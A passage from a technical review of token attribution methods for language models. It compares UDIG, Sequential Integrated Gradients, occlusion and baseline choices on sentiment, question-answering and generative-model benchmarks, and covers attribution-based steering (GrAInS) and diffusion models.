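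3. Apply Monotonize to the anchor, as in DIG.

Because each search starts from a point on the line, one odd choice of anchor does not affect the next search. UDIG also replaces the padding baseline with the mask token. A baseline should produce an output near zero, so Sinha Roy and Kundu justify the change by feeding their model sequences of only mask tokens or only padding tokens. At a length of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for mask tokens and 0.80 for padding, and at 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. For a single token, the outputs were nearly the same (1.36 and 1.40).

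They tested UDIG on the same three sentiment datasets, but only with DistilBERT and BERT. They used the full test sets of SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes (1,821 and 1,066 examples) and about 650 reviews from IMDB. They ran both DIG and UDIG with one round of up-sampling. The completeness errors below are medians.

| Dataset | Model | IG log-odds | DIG log-odds | UDIG log-odds | DIG error | UDIG error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
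| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.229 | −1.653 | 33% | 25% |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.835 | −1.024 | 44% | 26% |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.569 | −0.566 | −0.966 | 30% | 20% |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.598 | −0.739 | −1.082 | 110% | 15% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.482 | −0.531 | 35% | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.935 | −0.912 | −1.073 | 72% | 26% |

UDIG had the best log-odds in every setting. It also had the best comprehensiveness in all of them except SST2 with BERT, where it tied with DIG at 0.293. IG had slightly better sufficiency than UDIG on Rotten Tomatoes with both models.

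The other task was question answering on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. BERT predicts where the answer starts and ends, and Sinha Roy and Kundu explained both predictions for 950 questions, this time masking the top 50% of tokens. The differences were small. For the start of the answer, comprehensiveness was 0.742 for UDIG, 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for DIG, and sufficiency was 0.446, 0.472 and 0.523, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order for the end of the answer.

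These experiments also retest DIG, which does less well than in the original paper. It was worse than IG on all four SQuAD scores and on all three scores for Rotten Tomatoes with BERT. On IMDB with DistilBERT, where the original log-odds had been −0.878 for DIG and −0.446 for IG, the two methods scored about the same. The smaller sample and the up-sampling may account for some of the change, but they should not be enough to eliminate such a large gap.

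Both methods have high completeness errors. UDIG's are lower than DIG's in every test, including the two on SQuAD (about 19% and 20% against 37% and 38%), but all are far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. An error of 25% means that the sum of the word scores is off by a quarter of the correct total, so the scores are poor estimates of the integral that is supposed to justify them. The errors are also hard to reconcile with the original figures for DIG on SST2 with DistilBERT, which were 4.9% without up-sampling and 3.7% with one round. Perhaps the two teams calculated the percentage differently.

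With 30 steps, DIG took twice as long as IG, and UDIG took six times as long. Sinha Roy and Kundu also compared the methods on Rotten Tomatoes with equal computing time, which allowed 60 steps for IG, 30 for DIG and 10 for UDIG. UDIG again had the best log-odds, at −1.128, against −0.936 for IG and −0.912 for DIG. This also beat the −1.073 that UDIG got with 30 steps, so here too a coarser sum did better.

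UDIG changes both the path and the baseline, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage comes from the path. The IG scores it is compared with on SST2 are identical to those of Sanyal and Ren, who used a padding baseline, and DIG also uses padding. A fair test would give all three methods the same baseline, but Sinha Roy and Kundu do not report one. The baseline alone could explain the difference. Enguehard had already found that IG beats DIG when IG uses a mask baseline, and IG's log-odds with that baseline on SST2 with DistilBERT were −1.96, well ahead of UDIG's −1.653.

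## Sequential Integrated Gradients: moving one word at a time

Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) scores each word separately. It moves that word along a straight line from the mask token's embedding to its own and leaves every other word unchanged. Enguehard published the method in July 2023.

IG and DIG both move all the words at once. Halfway along IG's path for "the movie was good", the model receives four blended vectors. DIG keeps each vector nearer to some real word, but that word can change the sentence's meaning. "Bad" appears in much the same contexts as "good", so their embeddings may be close, and a sentence partway along the path could resemble "a film was bad". Enguehard argues that gradients from such a sentence reveal little about the original.

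### The formula and the choice of the mask token

For the j-th number in the embedding of word i, the attribution is:

SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

Here x′ⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of the mask token, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the original sentence with only word i masked. This is ordinary IG with a different baseline for each word. A word's raw score is the sum of its attributions over j. SIG then divides every raw score by the Euclidean length of the vector of scores for the whole sentence. In a two-word sentence, raw scores of 3 and −4 become 0.6 and −0.8. The division preserves the signs and the ranking, but the scores no longer show how far the output changed.

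In practice, SIG masks tokens, which can be pieces of words. In the review "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", the model's tokenizer splits the last word into "gr", "ea" and "siest". IG ranks "gr" among the most important tokens, while SIG ranks "ea" among them instead. When SIG masks "ea", the other two pieces remain and may be enough to identify the word.

The zero and padding baselines had drawn criticism before. When IG showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) mainly blamed the zero baseline. Enguehard argues that the untrained padding embedding might lie close to a real word, which would distort the attributions. The mask token replaces random words during training, so ideally it favours no word over another. Enguehard concedes that a trained token seems an odd choice for an uninformative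 baseline.

The argument fits SIG better than it fits IG. BERT's pre-training masks about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a sentence with one masked word looks familiar to the model. IG's baseline is a sentence made up entirely of masks, which does not. (The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), whose training uses masked text throughout, avoids this problem.)

### Why SIG gives the same word scores as occlusion

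Enguehard gives a completeness equation for each word:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

The right-hand side is the output for the full sentence minus the output with word i masked, which is the word's occlusion score with the mask as the neutral token. So before normalisation, SIG gives each word the same score as occlusion does.

To see why, let g(α) be the output at the point α of the way along the path for word i. Only the numbers in that word's embedding change, so by the chain rule

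g′(α) = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ

and integrating from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x⁽ⁱ⁾). A curved path would give the same result. As *Time series saliency maps* (2025) points out, an integral of this kind depends only on the first and last points of the path.

The same fact holds for ordinary IG, but there it fixes only the total for the sentence, and the way that total is divided among the words depends on the path. In SIG only one word moves at a time, so that word gets the whole total and its score doesn't depend on the path. The path still affects how the score is divided among the numbers in the word's embedding, but the method adds those numbers up. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that if the input and baseline differ in one variable, that variable's attribution must equal the difference in output, and SIG creates this situation for each word.

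Occlusion takes much less compute than SIG. For a 25-word sentence, SIG with 50 interpolation points computes 1,250 gradients. Occlusion runs the model 26 times, once on the full sentence and once for each masked word, and needs no gradients. It also gives the exact value that SIG's finite sum approximates.

Other researchers were already using the calculation that needs less compute. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) scores a token in BERT by the output with the token present minus the output with a mask in its place. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) replaces the token with the padding embedding instead, which corresponds to SIG with a padding baseline.

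Enguehard does not mention occlusion. Time Interpret, the software library that accompanies Enguehard's work, includes the two methods as separate tools, and its SIG code advises users to reduce the number of steps on long texts without mentioning the shortcut. Later comparisons also treat the two as different. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema et al., 2025) tested both on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Occlusion had the better average faithfulness score on all three tasks, with 3.01 against 1.36 for SIG on one of them. *Noiser* does not explain the gap. The two methods must agree if they explain the same output with the same replacement token and SIG adds up signed attributions along a fine enough path, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in the experiment. Most likely, the replacement tokens differed or the experiment used vector lengths instead of signed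 sums.

### What SIG does with interactions

The toy functions show how SIG's scores differ from IG's. The third function in the table is new and equals x1 + x2, capped at 1. It represents a review in which either of two words of praise is enough for a positive prediction. The input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0).

| Function | Change in output | IG | SIG before normalisation | Sum of SIG scores | SIG after normalisation |
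| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2·x1·x2 | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |

The SIG scores for the product function count the same 2 units twice, as single-word deletions do. For the capped function, removing either variable leaves the output at 1, so both get zero, although together they account for the whole output. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an early paper on integrated gradients, calls this a common pitfall of scoring features by removing them, because the change in output can be large or small depending on whether a feature works jointly with the others or substitutes for them.

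The third row is a form of saturation, the problem that IG was designed to solve. IG handles it by starting from an empty input, where the first word of praise still makes a difference. SIG starts from a sentence that is complete except for one word. In a review with plenty of praise, the probability may already be close to its maximum without that word, in which case every positive word gets a score near zero.

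Raw SIG scores do contain some information about interactions that IG's lack. With two words, the sum of the scores minus the change in output is

[F(1,1) − F(0,1)] + [F(1,1) − F(1,0)] − [F(1,1) − F(0,0)] = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

which is exactly the interaction between them: 0 for the sum, 2 for the product and −1 for the capped function. In longer texts, an interaction among three words counts three times in the sum of the scores instead of once, so the excess mixes interactions of different sizes and does not identify the words involved. Normalisation destroys even this clue. After it, the sum and product functions have identical scores again, as they do under IG.

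Enguehard also states that SIG fails to preserve symmetry between words, but the counterexample in the paper's appendix does not work. It uses a model with F(x1, x2) = F(x2, x1) and a text in which both words are the same word w. The two raw scores are F(w, w) − F(mask, w) and F(w, w) − F(w, mask), which are equal because F(mask, w) = F(w, mask).

### The completeness gap and the cost

SIG gives every word its own baseline, so its scores don't necessarily add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for a fully masked one. Enguehard measured this gap for BERT on SST2, where sentences average about 25 words. The number of gradients below is for a sentence of that length.

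| Method | Points per path | Gradients | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Completeness gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 50 | 50 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| SIG | 50 | 1,250 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 4.82 |
| IG | 250 | 250 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.055 |
| IG | 10 per word | 250 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.066 |
| SIG | 10 | 250 | 0.373 | 0.322 | 4.93 |

In IG, the gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in the output is numerical error, which shrinks as the number of points increases. SIG's gap comes from the way its scores overlap, so adding points does not remove it. A user therefore has to check SIG by comparing each word's score with that word's occlusion score, rather than the sum with the total change. But a user who has computed the occlusion scores could use them instead of SIG.

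Enguehard recommends SIG with few points for long texts, since with 10 points it still outperforms IG for the same amount of computation. The drop in comprehensiveness from 0.392 to 0.373 must be due to a less accurate integral, because an exact integral would give the same scores for any number of points. Occlusion would avoid this loss, and it would also have saved a great deal of time on full IMDB reviews. SIG took about five days to explain 2,000 of them with BERT or RoBERTa, and two days with DistilBERT, on one Nvidia T4 graphics processor.

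### How the baseline reverses DIG's advantage

Enguehard repeated the experiments of Sanyal and Ren with the same models and datasets, again removing or keeping the top 20% of words. Enguehard ran the Greedy version of DIG with 30 points and the other path methods with 50. The table gives the results for IG, DIG and SIG, in that order, with a mask baseline.

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
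| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −1.96 / −1.69 / −2.02 | 0.445 / 0.384 / 0.473 | 0.151 / 0.167 / 0.099 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −1.44 / −0.82 / −1.62 | 0.405 / 0.263 / 0.440 | 0.226 / 0.278 / 0.216 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.98 / −0.78 / −1.19 | 0.345 / 0.287 / 0.392 | 0.352 / 0.345 / 0.312 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −1.50 / −0.78 / −1.95 | 0.534 / 0.304 / 0.564 | 0.043 / 0.133 / 0.004 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −1.35 / −0.66 / −1.37 | 0.441 / 0.186 / 0.404 | 0.033 / 0.108 / 0.000 |
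| IMDB | BERT | −1.58 / −1.06 / −2.12 | 0.302 / 0.207 / 0.364 | 0.224 / 0.232 / 0.124 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.54 / −0.49 / −0.53 | 0.341 / 0.273 / 0.331 | 0.163 / 0.181 / 0.134 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.79 / −0.43 / −0.87 | 0.354 / 0.223 / 0.361 | 0.242 / 0.286 / 0.251 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −1.19 / −1.05 / −1.52 | 0.307 / 0.293 / 0.390 | 0.410 / 0.414 / 0.349 |

Plain IG beats DIG in 26 of the 27 comparisons, all except sufficiency with BERT on SST2, where DIG is ahead by 0.007. SIG has the best score in 23 comparisons, and IG in the other four: comprehensiveness with RoBERTa on IMDB, log-odds and comprehensiveness with DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, and sufficiency with RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes.

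The results with a padding baseline look very different:

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.95 / −1.22 / −1.99 | 0.251 / 0.310 / 0.466 | 0.273 / 0.237 / 0.108 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −0.73 / −0.81 / −1.35 | 0.227 / 0.249 / 0.398 | 0.315 / 0.287 / 0.244 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.66 / −0.88 / −1.30 | 0.235 / 0.292 / 0.393 | 0.398 / 0.374 / 0.331 |
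| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.47 / −0.81 / −2.16 | 0.186 / 0.297 / 0.585 | 0.201 / 0.153 / 0.006 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.50 / −0.63 / −0.86 | 0.169 / 0.187 / 0.291 | 0.114 / 0.099 / 0.021 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.58 / −0.97 / −1.96 | 0.117 / 0.192 / 0.352 | 0.288 / 0.229 / 0.152 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.42 / −0.50 / −0.75 | 0.208 / 0.257 / 0.378 | 0.190 / 0.184 / 0.109 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.36 / −0.35 / −0.77 | 0.151 / 0.153 / 0.318 | 0.312 / 0.310 / 0.266 |
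| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.80 / −1.06 / −1.55 | 0.201 / 0.267 / 0.360 | 0.414 / 0.416 / 0.393 |

Here DIG beats IG in 25 of 27 comparisons, and SIG is the best method in all 27. So the original finding that DIG outperforms IG holds, but only with the baseline that Sanyal and Ren used.

Log-odds are probably not comparable between the two tables. Gradient times input has no baseline, so its scores should be the same in both experiments. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are nearly unchanged, but its log-odds with BERT on SST2 go from −0.263 in the mask experiment to −0.454 in the padding experiment, probably because the log-odds test replaces the top words with whichever token serves as the baseline. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are safer for comparing baselines because they delete the words instead.

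Averaged over the nine settings, comprehensiveness comes to:

| Baseline | IG | DIG | SIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.393 |
| Mask | 0.386 | 0.269 | 0.413 |

With a padding baseline, replacing IG's straight path with a bent one gains 0.051. Keeping the straight path and switching the baseline to the mask token gains 0.192, nearly four times as much. SIG is less sensitive to the choice of baseline, perhaps because one strange token in an otherwise normal sentence disturbs the model less than many do. The choice still affects SIG, though. With RoBERTa on IMDB, its comprehensiveness is 0.404 with the mask and 0.291 with padding.

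SIG is equivalent to occlusion, so the sentences along its path have no effect on its word scores. Its results therefore can't be evidence, as Enguehard takes them to be, that the interpolated sentences should stay close in meaning to the original. SIG measures the effect of masking one word in an intact sentence, while IG gives each word a share of the effect of masking them all.

Deletion tests favour SIG because it ranks words by how much the output changes when one of them is masked, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the top fifth are removed. If the test masked only one word, no method could outperform occlusion, which ranks words by exactly this change. Interactions between words mean the advantage isn't guaranteed when several are removed, but SIG's wins are still weak evidence that it explains the model better more broadly. It is more surprising that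 IG with a mask baseline comes so close to SIG's scores with a twenty-fifth of the computation.

### Whether discreteness is the main problem

DIG was designed to avoid points that correspond to no word. With a mask baseline, IG moves every word through such points at once and still beats DIG in almost every comparison. Enguehard concludes that this result seems to undermine the importance of discreteness. For these sentiment models, at least, the choice of baseline matters more than whether the path stays near real words.

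Defenders of DIG could reply that nobody in this exchange measured how close the straight line from the mask token comes to real words. If the mask embedding is about equally far from all words, the line from it might stay closer to real words than the line from padding does. The mask would then be a solution to the out-of-distribution problem rather than evidence against it. Sanyal and Ren could also point out that they chose DIG's settings for a padding baseline. Enguehard tested only the Greedy version with the mask, and its comprehensiveness hardly changed, possibly because the integral was poorly approximated.

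UDIG, the variant of DIG with evenly spaced anchors, partly tests that second reply, because Sinha Roy and Kundu designed its bent path for the mask baseline. It did no better overall than IG's straight path with the same baseline. UDIG's comprehensiveness is lower than Enguehard's scores for IG in all six settings that both papers cover, and its sufficiency is better in only two. On SST2 with DistilBERT, for instance, comprehensiveness is 0.389 for UDIG and 0.445 for IG. The papers used different samples of IMDB reviews, but the result is the same on the other two datasets.

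The case for DIG is stronger for models without a mask token. Enguehard recommends padding for GPT-2, and with padding DIG consistently beats IG on the BERT-type models. That advantage may not carry over to GPT-2, and occlusion with a padding token beats both methods wherever Enguehard's results for SIG apply.

The dispute over monotonic paths turns out to matter little here. Enguehard's argument against DIG's monotonicity condition is theoretical. The finite sum

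Σₖ f(g(cₖ)) × [g(tₖ₊₁) − g(tₖ)], with cₖ between tₖ and tₖ₊₁

requires the times tₖ to increase, but the position g(t) can go backwards. Take the function x² and a path that goes from 0 up to 2 and then back to 1. The first leg adds 4, the second subtracts 3, and the total is 1, the same as on the direct path. A method could therefore stop at actual words and skip the Monotonize step.

Enguehard gives this as the reason for leaving a combination of DIG and SIG out of the paper and puts its results in the accompanying code repository. This combination would move one word at a time along a path through its neighbours. If the integral were exact, the equivalence with occlusion would still hold, so every word would get the same score as under plain SIG. Any difference in the deletion scores would come from numerical error.

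### Baselines and SIG in a model of agency

In their 2025 study of BERTAgent, Aghababaei and colleagues got different results for both the mask baseline and SIG. The model scores text for agency, or the pursuit of goals, and the team explained its scores using IG with four baselines: zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens, and the mean of all RoBERTa's input embeddings. They left the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged.

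They used 300 interpolation points and four datasets:

- 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, with 25 to 64 tokens each
- 1,500 sentences from IMDB reviews, with 1 to 49 tokens
- 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of real or fictitious verbal aggression, with 5 to 40 tokens
- 300 very short tweets, with 2 to 14 tokens

For each text, Aghababaei and colleagues removed or kept a growing fraction of the words, starting with those with the largest absolute attributions, and recorded the absolute change in the output. The baselines differed little. Zero, padding and mean did about equally well, but the mask was consistently the worst. It had the lowest comprehensiveness on all four datasets, and its sufficiency was worse when the test kept few words. They describe the difference as statistically significant.

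This conflicts with Enguehard's results even for the same architecture. With RoBERTa on IMDB, switching from padding to the mask raised IG's comprehensiveness from 0.169 to 0.441. One study predicts agency as a number on a scale, while the other classifies sentiment into two classes. They also rank words differently. A ranking by absolute value puts words that oppose the prediction near the top, whereas a signed ranking puts them at the bottom. Neither study isolates these factors, so the results don't justify recommending the mask for every BERT-type model.

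How close a baseline's output was to zero, the usual criterion for choosing one, did not predict its deletion scores either. The mean baseline had the highest output on longer texts, yet it did as well as the zero baseline. The mask had the smallest error in approximating the integral but the worst faithfulness. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline because it was among the best on deletion scores and had the output nearest zero at almost every text length. Other methods avoid relying on a single baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several, including Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from real data.

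In the comparison of methods, SIG also used a zero baseline, with 300 points for the short tweets and 50 for the other datasets. It improved on IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. On the short tweets it took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for IG. DeepLIFT and GradientShap took about 0.05 seconds but were the least faithful on all four datasets. The zero baseline alone probably does not explain SIG's weak results, because SIG did well with a padding baseline in Enguehard's experiments, and padding and zero baselines gave IG similar results here. The results suggest that occlusion's advantage in deletion tests is smaller on some tasks than the sentiment results imply.

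Aghababaei and colleagues then asked three psychologists to judge IG's highlights on 200 texts. They dropped 22 because at least one psychologist thought BERTAgent got the direction of agency wrong. In the rest, the highlights usually covered most of the passages that expressed agency, but about 20% of the texts had false alarms. Agreement between the psychologists was uneven. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.65 for one pair and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the other two.

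The ratings measure plausibility, and the psychologists did not see the raw attributions. The team had already set to zero any score whose sign was opposite to that of the overall prediction, and hidden scores below the average. It had also merged words that belong together grammatically. For example, in a sentence that describes people as "not lazy", IG gave most of the credit to "not", so the team added the scores of the words in the phrase. The sum cannot separate the effect of "not" by itself from its effect on "lazy".

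## Integrated Gradients on large generative language models

Anyone who uses IG to explain an answer from a generative model such as Llama or GPT-2 has to decide which number to explain. A sentiment classifier returns one number for a short text, but a generative model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it adds a token to the answer. Most generative models also have no mask token to serve as a baseline.

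Prompts can be much longer than a sentence from a film review, and for long prompts IG needs much less computation than occlusion. Occlusion takes 1,001 runs of the model for a 1,000-token prompt, whereas IG needs the same 20 to 50 gradients however long the prompt is. In a timing from *Jacobian Scopes*, running the model took 0.069 seconds and computing the gradient added only 0.027 seconds.

### What to explain in a written answer

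The simplest target is the next token. A language model first computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(z_y) / Σᵥ exp(z_v), where z_v is the logit of token v

Attributing a token's logit can give a different explanation from attributing its probability. If a word in the prompt raises all the logits by the same amount, it gets a positive attribution for the logit of every token, even though it changes no probability.

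For a whole answer, a natural target is the log-probability, which adds up over the answer's tokens y₁ to yₙ:

log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

IG satisfies linearity, so running it once on this sum gives each word in the prompt x the total of its attributions for the separate answer tokens.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, explain the difference between a preferred answer and a dispreferred one instead:

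f(x) = log P(preferred | x) − log P(dispreferred | x)

In a question about the capital of Australia, the word "capital" makes both "Canberra" and "Vienna" more likely. These effects would largely cancel, and most of the credit for preferring "Canberra" would go to "Australia". A word with a negative score favours the dispreferred answer.

### Early tokens and the path from zero

*Jacobian Scopes* demonstrates the baseline problem on LLaMA-3.2 1B. In a text about a person, a single gradient at the real input traces the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia". IG with a zero baseline and 20 interpolation points instead gives large scores to tokens near the beginning of the text, and "Columbia" no longer stands out.

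The gradients along the path explain these scores. At about 1% of the way from zero to the real embeddings, the gradients are large and fall almost entirely on the first few tokens, declining roughly exponentially over later tokens. Halfway along, they are often largest for function words such as "and". They resemble the gradient at the real text only near the end of the path. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes the early pattern to attention sinks, the known tendency of these models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of their meaning. Because the gradients near zero are large, they dominate the average.

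Normalisation may contribute too. Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before each layer's computations, and a function that does this has steep gradients near zero. For example, f = x1/√(x1² + x2²) depends on the ratio of x1 to x2 but not on their overall size. Its gradient is (0.128, −0.096) at the input (3, 4), and a hundred times as large, (12.8, −9.6), at 1% of that input.

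How much this matters depends on how the token score is computed. Multiplying the second gradient by the input gives (38.4, −38.4). The signed sum is 0, which is correct because moving along this line does not change f, but the vector's length is about 54, compared with 0.54 at the real input. *Jacobian Scopes* scores tokens by vector length, so steep gradients near zero can inflate its IG scores even where they would cancel in the usual sum. The cancellation would be incomplete in a real model, where some connections bypass the normalisation, and it would not explain why the excess falls on early tokens. Still, the demonstration does not establish that signed IG has the same bias to the same degree.

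### How much the path costs in accuracy

The alternative that *Jacobian Scopes* proposes needs one gradient instead of 20. It measures how strongly the embedding xₜ of a token can push the model's final hidden vector h in a chosen direction v:

Influence of token t = ‖vᵀ × ∂h/∂xₜ‖

The direction v determines what the score explains. In Semantic Scope, v represents the target token, so the score is the length of the gradient of that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to h most alters the whole probability distribution. Temperature Scope uses the direction of h, because the length of h controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

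The benchmark covers 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage that people can complete only by reading the whole context. In the other dataset, it predicts the last word of an English translation, given the German original and the rest of the translation. The test replaces the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averages the change in the correct token's log-probability. Lower is better, and each cell gives LAMBADA first and translation second.

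| Model | Gradient times input | IG | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.19 / −1.04 | −1.30 / −1.06 | −1.32 / −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.12 / −0.77 | −0.69 / −0.61 | −1.16 / −0.78 | −1.17 / −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.71 / −1.36 | −1.68 / −1.24 | −1.77 / −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.39 / −1.12 | −1.34 / −1.01 | −1.41 / −1.15 |
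| Gemma-3 1B | −1.56 / −1.36 | −0.69 / −0.87 | −1.64 / −1.30 | −1.67 / −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.50 / −1.34 | −1.78 / −1.06 | −1.81 / −1.20 |

Comparing the first two columns shows the effect of the path. With a zero baseline, IG reduces to gradient times input if only the last interpolation point, the real text, is kept. Adding the other 19 points made the result worse in six of the twelve settings, changed it by 0.01 or less in five, and improved it in one. Results got much worse for LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, while both Qwen models were almost unaffected. On this evidence, the effect of the path depends on the model, although *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that integrating along it lowers the quality of attributions.

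Some of these differences also depend on the test. When *Jacobian Scopes* replaced the top tokens with padding instead of zeros, IG's large deficit on Gemma-3 1B disappeared (−0.81 on LAMBADA, against −0.80 for gradient times input), as did its one clear win, on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The deficit on LLaMA-3.2 3B remained, at −0.77 against −1.32 on LAMBADA, so the LLaMA result is the best evidence that integrating along a path from zero makes IG's attributions worse.

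The evidence that the new methods are better than simple gradients is weaker. In the zero-vector test, one of the Scopes significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve settings. But each comparison used the best of three Scopes, chosen by its average on the same passages, against the better of only two older methods. Several margins were small, such as 0.036 for LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA.

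*Jacobian Scopes* cites DIG but tests only ordinary IG, so its results do not show whether DIG's path, which stays near real words, would avoid the early-token problem. SIG would avoid it because it keeps the rest of the prompt intact. However, occlusion did better than SIG in Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' tests on generative models.

### Using attributions to steer a model

Nguyen and colleagues use IG to change what a model does. Their method, GrAInS, finds the tokens that push the model towards good or bad answers and turns them into a steering vector, which it adds to the model's hidden states while the model writes. It does not retrain the model. For text models, the procedure is:

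1. For each of 50 example prompts, compute IG attributions for the difference between the preferred and the dispreferred answer.
2. Replace the three tokens with the most positive scores with the baseline, and record how the hidden vector at the last token changes in every layer. Do the same for the three tokens with the most negative scores.
3. Find the main direction of change across the examples for each group, and subtract the negative group's direction from the positive group's.
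4. Add a multiple of the result to the hidden vectors during generation, and rescale them to their original length.

Nguyen and colleagues compared attribution methods by changing only how they chose the tokens. SmoothGrad, one of the alternatives, averages gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and adherence to a supplied context (FaithEval).

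| Test | No steering | Random tokens | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 34.15 | 38.47 | 41.68 | 45.06 | 47.37 |
| Toxigen | 48.10 | 52.66 | 55.28 | 58.32 | 60.94 |
| FaithEval | 68.00 | 67.29 | 69.12 | 71.13 | 70.94 |
| Average | 50.08 | 52.81 | 55.36 | 58.17 | 59.75 |

With five interpolation points, IG did best on average, although SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on FaithEval. Random tokens produced 28% of IG's average gain, so part of the benefit does not depend on good attributions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell when Nguyen and colleagues explained each answer's log-probability separately instead of the difference between them, from 47.37% to 45.29% with Llama and from 59.85% to 57.02% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

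Steering accuracy measures faithfulness indirectly, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested the attributions more directly. On TruthfulQA, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made both models favour the preferred answer more, and removing those with the most positive scores made them favour it less. So even with only five points, the signs of the scores reflect how tokens affect these models' preferences. The test did not include another attribution method, so it gives no reason to choose IG over one that needs less compute.

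### Whether the two sets of results conflict

GrAInS looks like a success for IG and *Jacobian Scopes* like a failure, but they ask different things of it.

| | *Jacobian Scopes* | Nguyen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Target | Logit of one token | Difference between two answers |
| Baseline | Zero embeddings | A neutral embedding, such as zero or a mask |
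| Interpolation points | 20 | 5 |
| Token score | Length, without a sign | Signed sum |
| Measure | Change in log-probability after removing top tokens | Accuracy after steering |
| Result for IG | Best in 1 of 12 settings | Best on average and in 2 of 3 tasks |

The contrastive target may reduce the early-token bias. If an attention sink affects both answers equally, its contribution cancels in the difference. Signed sums may reduce the bias further, for the reason given above. Neither study varies these choices separately, so they remain possible explanations.

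IG was also compared with different methods. Steering requires signed scores, and the sign of a raw gradient score is not very meaningful. Summing the gradient's components gives the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, which does not correspond to removing a word or to any other natural change. Gradient times input does measure movement between zero and the word, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. It might have matched IG with a fifth of the computation, as it did in *Jacobian Scopes* with the Qwen models. GrAInS therefore shows that IG can select useful tokens, but not that the path is necessary for this.

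### The mask token in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made of mask tokens and fills it in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Training replaces a random share of the words in each text, from none to all, with mask tokens and teaches the model to restore the originals. The mask token therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position".

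Madsen and colleagues built the eight-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B on this principle. They argue that an attribution is faithful, for a given set of interventions such as masking words, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much an intervention will change the output. The predicted and observed changes must differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the inputs that the intervention creates.

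Masking words meets the validity condition in Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, but replacing them with zeros or padding does not meet it in most autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right. Deletion tests and occlusion are therefore better justified in a diffusion model.

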